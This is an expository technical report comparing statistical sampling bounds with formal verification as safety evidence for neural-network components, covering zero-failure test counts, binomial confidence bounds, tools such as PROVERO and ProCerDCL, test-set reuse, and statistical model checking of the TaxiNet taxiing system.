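# Statistical testing and exhaustive proof as safety evidence for learned components

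## What a test result says and what a proof says

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is nearly always a neural network, which multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the products, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats this layer by layer. Researchers have trained such networks to spot no-entry signs from a taxiing aircraft and to steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Before anyone relies on a learned component, an engineer has to show that it fails rarely enough, or that it cannot fail within stated limits.

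Statistical testing and exhaustive proof can both support such a claim. In statistical testing, the engineer runs the component on many random inputs, counts the failures and infers a bound on the failure rate. In exhaustive proof, usually called formal verification, a program proves that no input in a stated set makes the component fail. These are different claims, and much of the argument over which evidence is worth the effort is about which claim a given use needs.

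### One network, three questions

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, print a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, here a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its first three neurons compute 4a + b, −2b and b − a, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative value with zero. The middle neuron therefore always outputs zero. Take one neuron of the next layer as the output y. With the printed weights and no biases,

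y = 3(4a + b) − 5 · max(0, b − a).

The property to check is that y is never negative, as it should be if y were the distance a vehicle should keep from the one ahead. When a is at least b, the formula reduces to 12a + 3b, which cannot be negative. When a is smaller than b, it reduces to 17a − 2b, which is negative whenever a < 2b/17. The violations fill a thin triangle along one edge of the square of possible inputs.

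The existence question is whether any input violates the property. Some do, such as a = 0 and b = 1, which give y = −2. The share question is what share of the inputs violates it. The violating inputs form a triangle that covers 1/17 of the square, or about 5.9%. The threshold question is whether that share is below a limit fixed in advance. It is below a limit of 10% but not one of 5%.

If the answer to the existence question is "no", the share is zero, which also answers the other two questions. A "yes" leaves those two almost entirely open, since the triangle could cover a billionth of the square or half of it. The main criticism of formal verification in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) is that, in its usual form, it does not measure how bad a network is once a counterexample is found. Some properties can only be defined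 in terms of shares. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats demographic parity, a fairness requirement that no single input can violate because it compares how often different groups receive a favourable output.

The questions also differ in difficulty. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) places them in separate complexity classes, even for ReLU networks only three neurons wide. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Counting violations exactly is #P-complete, and deciding whether they are a majority (a threshold of one half) is PP-complete; computer scientists believe both are harder still. Where inputs vary continuously, the count becomes a volume, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks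 for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on the result that computing this volume exactly is #P-hard. These results concern exact answers in the worst case. Sampling can take far less computation because it gives only an estimate, which may be slightly off and is occasionally wrong.

### The failure probability as an integral

Talk of a network's "failure probability" can sound odd, because a network that has finished learning is deterministic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes the point for aircraft components: an input that produces a wrong answer once will produce it every time. The chance lies entirely in which input comes next. Let D(x) be the density of the input distribution, the probability law that stands for the inputs met in use. The failure probability is then

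p = ∫ 1[x violates the property] · D(x) dx,

where the bracketed term equals 1 for a violating input and 0 for any other. The integral adds up the probability of all the bad inputs. If the inputs are discrete, a sum replaces it.

So p depends on the network, the property and the distribution. The toy network has p = 1/17 only if all points of the square are equally likely. If a is always below 0.1 in use and the distribution is otherwise uniform, the same weights and property give p = 0.575. If a never falls below 0.2, p is zero. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same integral for image classifiers, with the "operational profile" (a description of how people will use the software) as D. They interpret the result as a long-run frequency, the fraction of failures in an endless sequence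 of independent inputs.

A proof shows that the bracketed term is zero for every input in the set. The integral is then zero for every distribution confined to that set, so "proved safe" implies p = 0 regardless of how likely each of those inputs is.

The converse does not hold. On inputs where a is at least b, the toy network computes y = 12a + 3b. If we require y to be strictly positive on those inputs, the property fails at exactly one point, a = b = 0. Under a uniform distribution a single point has probability zero, so p = 0, but a complete verifier (a program that, given enough time, proves the property or returns a counterexample) would return that point. Webb and colleagues at first equate an integral of zero with a formally verifiable network, which is slightly too generous. In their discussion they concede that counterexamples may lie on a set of measure zero, and that this matters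 if an adversary picks the inputs. On a digital computer the number of inputs is finite, so the bad point would have a minute positive probability instead, but we could not distinguish it from zero with any feasible number of random draws.

### Failure probability and confidence

Sampling can bound p but can't give its exact value. A typical result is "the component fails on at most 1 input in 1,000, with 99% confidence", which the literature calls a PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") bound. The 1 in 1,000 is a claim about the component, while the 99% describes the testing procedure. Engineers who use the procedure on many components will issue a correct bound at least 99% of the time in the long run. In the remaining cases, the sample happens to contain too few failures, and the true rate is higher than the bound, possibly much higher.

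The bound puts the safe share of inputs at 99.9% or more, with 99% confidence, so reading the sentence as "99% of inputs are safe" is a mistake. Multiplying the two numbers into one overall risk is also a mistake. About 4,600 failure-free draws support the sentence as it stands, and more failure-free draws would support either a lower failure rate at the same confidence or a higher confidence at the same rate.

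A confidence level accounts only for chance in the sampling. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the failure probability of a small classifier of points in a square. The method divides the square into 250 × 250 cells, estimates the error rate in each, and weights the cells by how often inputs fall there. This gives an estimate of 0.004891, with an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. But the same classifier got 1.8% of its test points wrong, more than three times the bound. If the test points are fair draws from the input distribution, the test error rate and the paper's figure estimate the same quantity. One possible cause of the gap is that, in cells without data, the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct, and so tends to undercount its errors. The bound also looks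 too tight. With the listed variance of 0.000004, the paper's formula gives a bound near 0.009, so either the values listed as variances are standard deviations or the calculation omitted a square root.

The procedure in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) answers the threshold question with a yes or no. The answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the true rate is outside a stated margin of error around the threshold. Within that margin, the procedure may give either answer.

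The meaning of δ varies between papers. In this report, δ is the allowed chance of a wrong bound, and confidence is 1 − δ. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses δ for the failure probability but still calls 1 − δ a confidence. Conformal prediction bounds the next value by ranking it against earlier ones. In its basic form, it makes a single probability claim about the earlier data and the new value together, so there is only one number to report.

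### Per input, per demand, per hour

Safety requirements are rarely stated as a rate per input. Industrial standards distinguish functions that act on demand from functions that act continuously. NTNU and SINTEF, a university and a research institute in Norway, interpret a demand in the process-industry standard IEC 61511 as a predefined state or event that requires the safety function to respond. The standard recommends using the average probability of failure on demand for functions with few demands, and a probability of failure per hour for functions that work continuously. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the hourly measure as an average frequency of dangerous failures.

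If every failed input counts as a failure of the system, conversion is multiplication:

failures per hour = (failures per input) × (inputs per hour).

The same holds with demands in place of inputs. If a demand arises once in two years, an emergency shutdown that fails on 1 demand in 100 produces a dangerous event only about once in 200 years, or 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A camera network that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so at one error in 1,000 images it makes 36 errors an hour. To stay below 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, it would need an error rate below 3 × 10⁻¹² per image.

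Most real systems do not fail on one bad image, so the conversion depends on the design around the network. Pai works with an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the warning to be lost at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour, and an average flight lasts four hours. A fault tree, which traces how component failures lead to system failures, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He still labels it "per flight", though it now works as an allowance per sign.

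The network receives twelve images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign once enough of them contain a detection. If misses are independent, the allowance permits the network to miss 49% of images when one detection is enough, about 12% when six are necessary, and only 0.0017% when all twelve are. If misses come all together or not at all, as they might when fog covers the sign and the twelve images look nearly alike, the permitted rate is 0.02% whatever the confirmation rule. Deriving a per-image error rate from a target for the aircraft therefore requires knowing both the confirmation rule and the dependence between images.

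### What each method must be given

To sample, a tester needs an input distribution that matches real use and a way to draw from it. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call this match an essential prerequisite for performance guarantees on unseen data. Ordinary datasets often don't match use because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, developers tend to collect training data in balanced proportions so that the network does well on both common and rare categories.

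The draws must also be independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive video frames are neither. The tester also needs a way to judge each output. For the toy network, that means checking the sign of y. For a photograph, someone who knows what it shows usually has to label it, which costs money. The tester must be able to run the network but doesn't need to inspect its internals, so size and architecture affect how much computation each test takes but not the reasoning behind the bound.

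A proof starts from a verification query, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as a triple: the network with all its weights, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier looks for an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second. To prove safety, the engineer uses the output condition to describe the unsafe outputs, and the proof succeeds if the verifier establishes that no such input exists. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states the property positively: if the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. The input set is typically bounded and centred on a nominal input, as *SAVER* (2024) observes, whereas a distribution used for sampling can have unbounded support. The proof requires no distribution, assumption of independence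 or labelled examples.

The hard part of a proof is stating the property formally. There is no known way to express "never call a red light green" as conditions on pixels. Mangal, Nori and Orso remark in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that people use neural networks exactly when a logical specification of correctness is unavailable. Verifiers of image networks therefore often prove local robustness instead, meaning that no small change to a given image alters the answer. But a useless network can also be robust, as Zhao and colleagues note with the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture. A proof of its robustness would be valid but would not show whether it recognises dogs.

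There are four views on which evidence to collect. Webb and colleagues hold that sampling is enough for many uses, if not most, because most practical applications accept some level of risk. Defenders of exhaustive proof answer that only proof covers every case, since testing always leaves some inputs untried. Others would reserve proof for components whose permitted failure rate is so low that no practical number of samples could confirm it. The fourth view is that the two should be combined. Mangal and colleagues propose analysing the weights to guide the sampling, while Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, analyse them to compute a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour.

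## The case for sampling: failure-rate bounds that do not depend on the number of inputs

Webb and colleagues hold that most uses tolerate some failures. For these uses, the engineer needs an upper bound on the failure probability p, not proof that p is zero. Baluta and colleagues agree in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, and cite proposed road-safety standards that would set failure rates for a self-driving car's perception system. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, gives the same reason for measuring how often random changes to an image alter the classifier's answer, rather than whether any change can.

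*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds a reason from training. Training for average accuracy leaves a network brittle, while training against the worst possible change to each image makes it over-cautious and less accurate. Requiring the right answer under most changes, as control engineers often do, avoids much of both problems.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest bound comes from a test in which nothing fails. If each independent draw fails with probability p, then n draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component that fails on 1% of inputs passes all 100 draws about 37% of the time. Passing 100 draws is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

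To claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most p, the engineer needs enough draws that any worse component would have passed them all with probability at most δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)).

Since −ln(1 − p) is always slightly larger than p, the simpler condition

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p

is always sufficient. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, which gives the "rule of three" familiar from clinical trials: n tests without a failure support a rate of at most 3/n. At 99% the 3 becomes 4.6. We can also solve for the rate, as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, does: n clean tests support a bound of 1 − δ^(1/n).

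The table lists the number of failure-free tests needed for each limit. The last column assumes that one processor runs one test at a time and that each test takes 70.9 milliseconds, the time Baluta and colleagues quote for an optimised 152-layer image classifier.

| Limit on p | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% | Computing time at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 33 seconds |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5 minutes |
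| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 54 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 461,000 | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 3.8 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 38 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 10 years |

A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, but raising confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number. The times in the last column are overestimates. Baluta and colleagues ran large image networks in batches and brought the average down to about 3 milliseconds per test. At that speed, the tests in the last row take 160 days. For even smaller failure rates, Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which steers the sampling towards failures.

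Sampling takes only computing time if software can judge the outputs. For example, software can check whether a perturbed image receives the same answer as the original. If a person has to label each photograph, even the test in the 10⁻⁴ row takes a lot of work.

### When some tests fail

There are three standard ways to calculate a bound on the failure rate even when some draws fail. Let p̂ be the fraction of the n draws that failed.

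Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ falls short of p by ε or more:

Pr(p̂ ≤ p − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

It holds for every p and ignores the fact that the count fluctuates much less when failures are rare. Chernoff bounds take this into account. A common form is

Pr(p̂ ≤ p − ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / 2p),

where a small p in the denominator makes the right-hand side much smaller.

The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation to it. After k failures in n draws, the upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

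Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. With k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − u)ⁿ, and we are back at the zero-failure rule. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) notes that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions about the input distribution. There is no need to solve the sum by hand, because u is a quantile of a beta distribution. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the matching lower limit to judge whether AI agents that revise themselves have really improved.

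The choice among the three matters a great deal for rare failures. To support "p is at most 10⁻³" at 99% confidence from a test without failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 million draws, the Chernoff bound 9,211 and Clopper-Pearson 4,603. For the same claim, Clopper-Pearson requires about 6,640 draws if one fails, about 8,400 if two fail and about 20,100 if ten fail. A few failures therefore don't rule out a strict limit, provided the engineer fixed the number of draws in advance.

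### Why the number of inputs drops out

None of these formulas depends on the number of values in each input, the number of weights in the network or the number of different inputs it could receive. Each test is recorded only as a pass or a fail, so independent tests behave like tosses of a biased coin whose only unknown is p. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

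The number of tests needed to cover a grid of inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The toy network from the previous section has two inputs, so trying ten values of each takes 100 tests. For a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, the same grid would have 10¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ points. With random sampling, 4,603 draws without a failure support the same bound for both networks.

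Baluta and colleagues tested their sampling tool, PROVERO, on 38 networks with between about 3,000 and 50 million hidden units, asking what share of small random changes to an image would alter the network's answer. On the five largest networks, which classify photographs, PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image, while ERAN, a formal verifier, ran out of time on all five. On the other 33, which read handwritten digits, ERAN reached no conclusion for more than half of the images once the allowed change per pixel exceeded 0.05. PROVERO gave an answer in over 95% of those undecided cases. However, a proof from ERAN would establish that no allowed change alters the answer, whereas a "yes" from PROVERO allows about one change in a thousand to do so.

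The number of inputs still matters in other ways. A distribution over images is much harder to specify than one over two numbers, and a failure rate can be hard to interpret when there are many inputs. Li and colleagues draw perturbations uniformly from a ball around an image. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so their bounds concern changes of almost the maximum size in random directions. A small p gives no protection against an attacker who can find a specific direction that causes failure.

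### What PROVERO promises, and at what cost

PROVERO answers the threshold question. The user supplies a threshold θ, a margin η and an allowed error δ, and the tool meets two conditions:

- if p ≤ θ, it answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if p > θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

The test may give either answer when p is between θ and θ + η, so a "yes" is evidence only that p is at most θ + η, a weaker claim than p ≤ θ.

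The obvious way to meet both conditions is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the middle of the margin. This takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws by Baluta and colleagues' version of the Chernoff bound. With θ = 0.1, η = 10⁻³ and δ = 0.01, that is over 55 million draws, or 1,083 hours of processor time at 70.9 milliseconds each. About 4,600 failure-free tests, which take five minutes, support the claim that p is at most 10⁻³ at the same confidence.

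Most of the difference comes from the question being asked. The 55 million draws are needed to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 10.1%, and either rate would produce millions of failures. The number of draws needed to measure a rate to within η grows as 1/η², whereas the number needed to show that a rate is below p, if no failures occur, grows only as 1/p. The second relation applies to an engineer who wants a bound on rare failures.

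The rest comes from a loose formula, whose factor of 12 allows for a p as large as 1 even though the decision concerns rates near 0.1. With the actual variance at 0.1, about 2 million draws are enough to meet both conditions, which takes 38 hours instead of 1,083.

PROVERO avoids most of this sampling by trying easier checks first. In the example above, where the true rate p is 0.3, it first checks whether p lies below the interval from 0.03 to 0.06, which would justify a "yes". This check fails, so it tries an interval above the threshold, from 0.15 to 0.25, finds that p lies above it, and returns "no" after 4,246 draws. If p is closer to the threshold, the tool keeps halving the intervals, and in the worst case it needs roughly as many draws as direct estimation. It gives each check a share of δ, so the chance that any of them goes wrong stays below δ.

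In the digit experiments with θ = 10⁻⁴, η = 10⁻³ and δ = 0.01, PROVERO used 80,424 draws per image on average, 687 times fewer than direct estimation. For three of the large photograph classifiers, it averaged between about 640,000 and 745,000. The factor of 687 makes PROVERO look more efficient than it is, because direct estimation uses far more draws than necessary. By direct calculation from the binomial distribution, a fixed test of about 10,600 draws that returns "yes" when at most four fail also meets both conditions at those digit settings.

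### Stopping as soon as the evidence is in

A fixed-size test wastes draws on components that are obviously good or obviously bad. An engineer can save draws by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they are convincing, but the guarantee then holds only if the engineer corrects for this.

Suppose a component fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and an engineer wants to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The engineer plans to make 2,995 draws and accept the component if none fails, which happens 5% of the time. If one fails, the engineer extends the test to about 4,740 draws, the number at which a single failure would still support the claim, and accepts if there has been no second failure. If there has been a second, the engineer extends the test again to about 6,300 draws and accepts if there has been no third. The chance of accepting at one of these three steps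 is 9.4%, although each looks like a valid 95% test, and further extensions raise that chance.

One remedy is to fix the checkpoints in advance and divide δ among them. Another is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, with probability 1 − δ, all of them contain p at once. The engineer may then stop at any moment for any reason. (Statisticians also have a sequential test that weighs two candidate rates against each other, which is common in simulations of whole systems.)

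Li and colleagues built both remedies into ProCerDCL, a tool that checks whether a network's predictions changed when it was compiled (translated into fast code for particular hardware). The tool updates the upper and lower confidence limits after each draw. It returns "yes" when the upper limit falls to θ, "no" when the lower limit rises above θ + η, and "none" if neither has happened by a preset maximum number of draws. Unlike PROVERO, it counts any "yes" or "no" inside the margin as an error, so its "yes" does support p ≤ θ.

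The comparison used each method to search for the largest perturbation at which a network's answer stayed stable enough, with 50 images in each of four settings. PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL. On a digit classifier, it averaged 375,000 per search, against 90,700 for ProCerDCL with a confidence sequence. The ratio fell to between 2.3 and 2.4 when ProCerDCL had to answer "yes" or "no" under PROVERO's looser conditions, which is the fairer comparison. ProCerDCL was also tested in 12,000 trials on artificial data with known failure rates. None of the 10,000 trials outside the margin gave a wrong answer, and only one of the 2,000 inside it gave a "yes" or "no".

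With θ = 10⁻³, ProCerDCL accepted 817 of 840 combinations of image and compiler, after a median of 13,312 draws. In the easiest cases it needed about 12,400 draws, 2.7 times the 4,603 required when the results are checked only once and contain no failures. The extra draws are needed because ProCerDCL can check the results repeatedly as they come in. With θ = 10⁻⁴, the easiest cases took about 129,000 draws, and some harder ones averaged over a million.

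### When the limit itself comes from the sample

So far the engineer has stated the property in advance. When the question is how far outputs can vary, the property has to come from the data, and the engineer can use scenario optimisation. The engineer draws N inputs, chooses the tightest limit that holds for all N outputs, and then bounds the chance that the next output will exceed it.

*SAVER* does this by enlarging or shrinking a target set until every sampled output just fits inside. For a violation probability of at most Δ with confidence 1 − β, it uses

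N ≥ (1/Δ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/β) + m),

where m is the number of quantities the engineer adjusts to fit the sample. Here m is 1, because only the size of the set changes. With Δ and β both at 0.001 the formula gives 12,510 samples. It is a conservative formula: for a single adjustable quantity, the zero-failure rule already holds exactly and gives 6,905.

The alternative in *SAVER* is to estimate the entire distribution of outputs to within 0.001, which takes 3,800,452 samples at the same confidence. In an example with heavy-tailed inputs, where extreme values are common, using this estimate reduced a target radius of 20,000 to about 770. Scenario optimisation reduced it only to about 16,200, because the set had to contain the most extreme of its 12,510 samples. The smaller set has a slightly weaker guarantee of 99.8%, because its radius is chosen to contain 99.9% of the sampled outputs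 and the estimation error must then be subtracted.

The formula for N includes m but not the number of network inputs. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) uses the scenario method to bound a network's outputs when its inputs are noisy. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the method to controllers for physical systems, where the sample size does not grow with the number of state variables. The paper first trains the controller by ordinary means, then uses the scenario method only for a final adjustment of a limited set of parameters. Each additional parameter fitted to the sample increases the number of samples required.

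### Test data and training data

The same distinction explains why bounds from test data are much tighter than bounds from training data. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) calls them test-set and train-set bounds. In a test-set bound, the network is fixed before the engineer draws the sample, so the bound is a binomial confidence interval. A train-set bound evaluates the network on the same data used to train it. Training adjusts the weights to do well on those examples, so success on them is much weaker evidence.

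A train-set bound has to allow for every network that training might have produced. Take a network with a million weights stored in 8 bits each, so that there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. If we share δ equally among them, the zero-failure rule becomes

n ≥ (ln(1/δ) + 8,000,000 · ln 2) / p,

which is about 5.5 billion examples for p = 10⁻³, against 4,603 fresh ones. The size of the network, absent from the test-set bound, now dominates.

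PAC-Bayes bounds reduce this penalty by giving some networks more weight than others before training begins. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that these bounds are now informative for neural networks, but that even the best are significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared the two approaches on small artificial tasks, the setting most favorable to PAC-Bayes bounds because holding out test data leaves less for learning. The tightest guarantee still came from the exact binomial bound on held-out data, with 40% of the data used to choose the classifier and 60% to test it. But that classifier's true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier. An engineer with little data may therefore have to accept a less accurate component to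 get a tighter guarantee on its error rate.

### One frozen network, one fresh sample

A test-set bound applies to one fixed function, defined by the software and hardware settings as well as the weights. Li and colleagues ran a digit classifier on single images instead of batches of 256, and 4 of 25,088 decisions changed because the compiler had chosen different arithmetic for each batch size. That rate, about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, is large enough to matter for a limit of 10⁻⁴. In another case, a compiler fault changed 52 of 10,000 predictions, so a certificate for "p at most 10⁻³" issued before compilation might well have been false afterwards.

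Retraining also changes the function. No general rule limits how far the failure rate p can move when the weights change, so every new version needs its own test, on a sample that nobody used to build or choose that version.

Suppose a team has ten versions and tests them all on the same 4,603 inputs, intending to release one that passes without a failure and to claim p ≤ 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. If every version actually fails at a rate just above the limit, each has about a 1% chance of a clean result. If they fail on different inputs, the chance that at least one comes through clean is 9.6%. With a hundred versions it is 63%, so the team would more likely than not issue a false claim. The remedy is to give each of the k versions an allowance of δ/k, which changes the rule to

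n ≥ ln(k/δ) / p.

The test set grows to 6,905 inputs for ten versions and to 9,206 for a hundred. The correction adds relatively few inputs because the required number grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of versions.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated tests of a single network. Li and colleagues ran a maximum of 22 to 32 tests per network in their searches, each at a different perturbation size and at 99% confidence. The guarantee for a whole search was therefore 68% to 78%. Dividing δ among the tests restored the guarantee to 99% but required about one and a half times as many draws.

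This correction works only if the team chose all the versions before looking at any results. Developers usually test a version, study its failures and use them to build the next one. Suppose the first version fails on 1% of inputs, so about 46 of the 4,603 tests fail. The team adds those 46 to the training data, and the new version passes the entire test. If it has only memorised the 46 answers, its failure rate on new inputs is still close to 1%, ten times the claimed limit. It may instead have learned something general, but the team can't tell which from the old test set.

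When k models are fixed in advance and evaluated on the same n test points, the largest estimation error grows as √(log k / n), but it can grow as √(k/n) when developers adapt the models to earlier results (*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, 2019). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that the guarantee for adapted models no longer gives a useful bound once there are as many models as test points.

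In practice, reusing a test set has done less harm than this worst case. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the best models still did well on newly collected images. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them amount to far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. This is reassuring for comparing models that get a sizeable share of images wrong, but less so for testing against a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, where memorising a few dozen test inputs is enough to produce a false pass.

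One way to keep some of the value of old data is to restrict what developers learn from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that reports the training score unless the test score differs noticeably, and adds random noise to what it reveals. Developers can then check many successive versions before the test set becomes unreliable, although the noise has to be small compared with the failure rate being estimated.

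*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the risk from kinds of failure that have not yet appeared in testing, based mainly on the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 20 kinds have each appeared once in 4,600 draws, the chance that the next input triggers a new kind is about 20/4,600, or 0.4%. If a team repairs every failure it finds, this figure also estimates the remaining failure rate, as long as each repair removes the whole kind and causes no new failures.

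Otherwise the team has to draw a new test set for every version. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses this as the baseline for judging cleverer schemes, and describes the number of samples as usually huge. To show that each of ten successive versions has a failure rate below 10⁻³, with 99% confidence in all ten claims together, the zero-failure rule requires 6,905 fresh inputs per version, or 69,050 in total. A simulator can produce those in an afternoon. If the inputs are photographs that people have to label, the team pays for 69,050 labels, and for at least 6,905 more each time it retrains after that.

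## Statistical model checking: sampling whole runs of a system that contains a network

When a network controls a system, its outputs change what the system does next, and therefore the network's next input. The next output may correct a single wrong one before it does harm, but several wrong outputs in a row may cause an accident.

Boeing developed the neural network TaxiNet for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and its angle to the centreline (the heading error). A controller chooses a steering action from these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimates the heading error correctly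 in 91.25% of images taken in bright light. If its mistakes were independent, there would be a 97% chance of at least one mistake in 40 images. Yet Watson and colleagues calculate that an aircraft that usually starts centred and straight has at most a 3% chance of straying too far from the centreline in 40 steps.

The error rate per image is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Failure has to be defined for a run, which is the whole sequence of states from the start of a simulation to its end.

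### Simulate, check, count, stop

A temporal property states what must hold over the course of a run. For the taxiing aircraft, one such property is "at each of the next 40 steps, the aircraft is within 8 metres of the centreline". In notation this is G≤40 (|cte| ≤ 8), where cte is the cross-track error and G means "at every step". A requirement adds a probability:

P≥0.99 [ G≤40 (|cte| ≤ 8) ].

In this section p is the probability that a run violates the property, so the requirement is p ≤ 0.01. Statistical model checking tests such a requirement by simulation:

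1. Start the simulator in a random initial state and let the system run, drawing weather, sensor noise and other random influences along the way.
2. Check the run against the property. Here 40 steps are always enough, and the check can end as soon as the aircraft is more than 8 metres out.
3. Add the result to the count of passes and failures.
4. Stop if the evidence is sufficient, and otherwise simulate another run.

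Separate runs are independent, even though successive images within a run are not, so the formulas for single inputs apply to runs unchanged. Each test requires 40 evaluations of the network plus the simulation, and the result holds for the real aircraft only as far as the simulator resembles it.

Properties without a time limit are harder to check. To check that the aircraft eventually reaches the gate, the tool must recognise when a run can no longer get there. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that doing this in general means storing the states visited, which gives up one of the method's main advantages, because a simulation normally needs to remember only the current state.

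### When to stop

Budde and colleagues trace the method to papers by Younes and Simmons and by Hérault and colleagues, who stop the simulation in different ways.

Younes and Simmons used the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. The engineer states two hypotheses with a gap between them. For a requirement near 1%, they could be:

- H₀: p ≤ p₀ = 0.005, so the controller is good enough;
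- H₁: p ≥ p₁ = 0.015, so it is not.

The gap from 0.5% to 1.5% is the indifference region, where the engineer accepts either answer. The engineer also sets two error rates: α, the allowed chance of rejecting a controller when H₀ is true, and β, the allowed chance of accepting one when H₁ is true. Let both be 0.01. After n runs with k failures, the test computes how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

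L = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The test rejects the controller if L reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 99, and accepts it if L falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/99. Otherwise, the test continues with another run.

With these numbers, every failure triples L and every pass lowers it by about 1%. If no run fails, the test accepts after 455 runs. One failure delays acceptance to run 565, and two delay it to run 675. Five failures in the first 93 runs lead to rejection. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 990 runs on average when p is 0.5% and about 690 when it is 1.5%. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs roughly 2,000. If p is inside the indifference region, the sequential test can take longer than the fixed one.

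Checking the results after every run does not invalidate the test, because Wald's limits allow for it. The limits are slightly approximate, so either error rate could be 0.0101 rather than 0.01. As with PROVERO's "yes", acceptance is evidence only that p is below the upper end of the region, which is 1.5% here.

Hérault and colleagues instead fix the number of runs in advance and estimate p, whereas Wald's test gives only a decision. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs for the estimate to be within one percentage point of the true value at 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision and confidence.

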